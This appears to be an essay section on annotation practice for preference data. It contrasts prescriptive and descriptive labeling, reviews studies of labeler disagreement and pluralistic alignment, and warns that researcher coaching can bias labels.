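The developer's purpose in collecting labels partly determines whether it matters that six choices in 100 depend on the coach. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In prescriptive labeling, people apply the one standard in the guidelines, whatever they personally think. A social media company needs this kind of label to enforce its content policy. In descriptive labeling, people give their own view, so the dataset works like a detailed survey, which is what a researcher needs to study what people find hateful. According to Röttger and colleagues, datasets whose creators never chose between the two approaches are of little use for either purpose.

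They illustrated the difference by assigning 60 people at random to three groups, which labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

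In an experiment on labeling hate speech, people who had to apply unstated criteria agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinion. With detailed guidelines, agreement rose by about 20 points, which the researchers attribute to the guidelines rather than to any feedback. This suggests that a team should test how well labelers do with written rules before it relies on coaching. However, rules for the overall quality of an answer leave much more to the labeler's judgment than rules for hate speech, which can settle most cases with a yes or no. The experiment also measured agreement within each group, not whether the labels matched what the guideline writers intended.

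Learned taste is a fault on the prescriptive view too. On that view, a labeler who likes lists does the job well by ignoring that preference when the guidelines discourage lists, but this justifies conforming to the guidelines, not to a coach. Röttger and colleagues say an advantage of prescriptive labeling is that the guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so people can challenge it. If a researcher passes a dislike of lists to a labeler through private corrections, nobody outside the team can challenge it.

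*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) makes an older case for independent judgment. Aroyo and Welty asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed treatment, but they disagreed about one saying that DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. The second sentence only implies that antibiotics treat typhus, so the disagreement correctly marks it as ambiguous. Aroyo and Welty found that increasingly precise guidelines removed such disagreement without improving the labels. They call this "perfuming the agreement scores".

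They also found that ordinary workers were about as accurate as medical experts on this task (81% and 79%). Experts more often marked a relation they knew to be true even though the sentence didn't express it. A researcher who knows a lot about a developer's plans may similarly read more into an answer than a user would.

Aroyo and Welty go too far when they claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. The year in which van Gogh painted *The Starry Night* doesn't depend on whom you ask, and if labelers disagree about it, some of them haven't checked. Independent opinions are also expensive to collect. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the pattern of answers became stable only with about 15 workers per sentence, whereas the InstructGPT project collected one label for most comparisons.

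Some independent answers also don't reflect a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases where someone gave clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They attributed 25 to people having no real view and 14 to people making up a preference on the spot. Because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, we can't infer how common either is overall. They recommend keeping disagreement when people hold different values, but rewriting the question when people understand it differently.

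Most labeling projects involve both kinds of question:

| Question about two answers | Suitable approach | Role of coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Does either give a wrong date? | Prescriptive | Point to the evidence |
| Does either break the developer's rules on medical advice? | Prescriptive | Explain the written rule |
| Would either offend the people it describes? | Descriptive at first, then prescriptive if the developer sets a limit | None until there is a limit |
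| Which has the better length or format? | Descriptive, unless the developer has chosen a style | None, or explain the chosen style |
| Which poem is more moving? | Descriptive | None |

InstructGPT's evaluation instructions mixed the two approaches. The rule that truthfulness usually outranks helpfulness is prescriptive. The advice for borderline cases, to ask which output you would rather receive from a customer assistant, invites a personal opinion. When a single ranking reflects both the rule and the labeler's opinion, nobody can tell which one decided it. Researchers could instead ask whether either output breaks a written rule, and separately which one the labeler would rather receive. They should correct labelers only on the first question.

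### Disagreement worth keeping

Descriptive labels are useful only if training preserves the differences between them. According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most RLHF methods still assume that all preferences come from a single reward function and treat disagreement as noise.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's responses to prompts related to gender, then trained seven models on the ratings. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses. Training on every rating reduced the models' toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on only the majority rating for each response.

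The result shows that a developer with a prescriptive goal can benefit from descriptive labels. It doesn't show that the models came to reflect the range of the raters' views, because less toxicity is a single standard. Ali and colleagues also found that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal (agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect), so a few labelers can't represent everyone of their gender or politics.

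Keeping the labels separate isn't enough if a later step merges them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method designed for diverse preferences can still lose them if it ends by selecting one of several acceptable answers as the target. Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that developers could instead train models that different groups can adjust to their own preferences, although they expected that choosing which groups to include would be hard.

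Coaching creates a problem for all such methods. In the two-coach example, software that looked for groups of labelers with different values might well find two, one that dislikes lists and one that doesn't. Those groups would reflect the tastes of the two researchers who coached them, and a developer that let users choose between the two styles would be presenting those tastes as a real difference among people.

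Outsiders can rarely check for this. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to release each annotator's labels instead of merged ones, and cites an analysis showing that makers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. If developers also recorded who coached each labeler, anyone could check whether similar labels came from people who think alike or from people who had the same coach.
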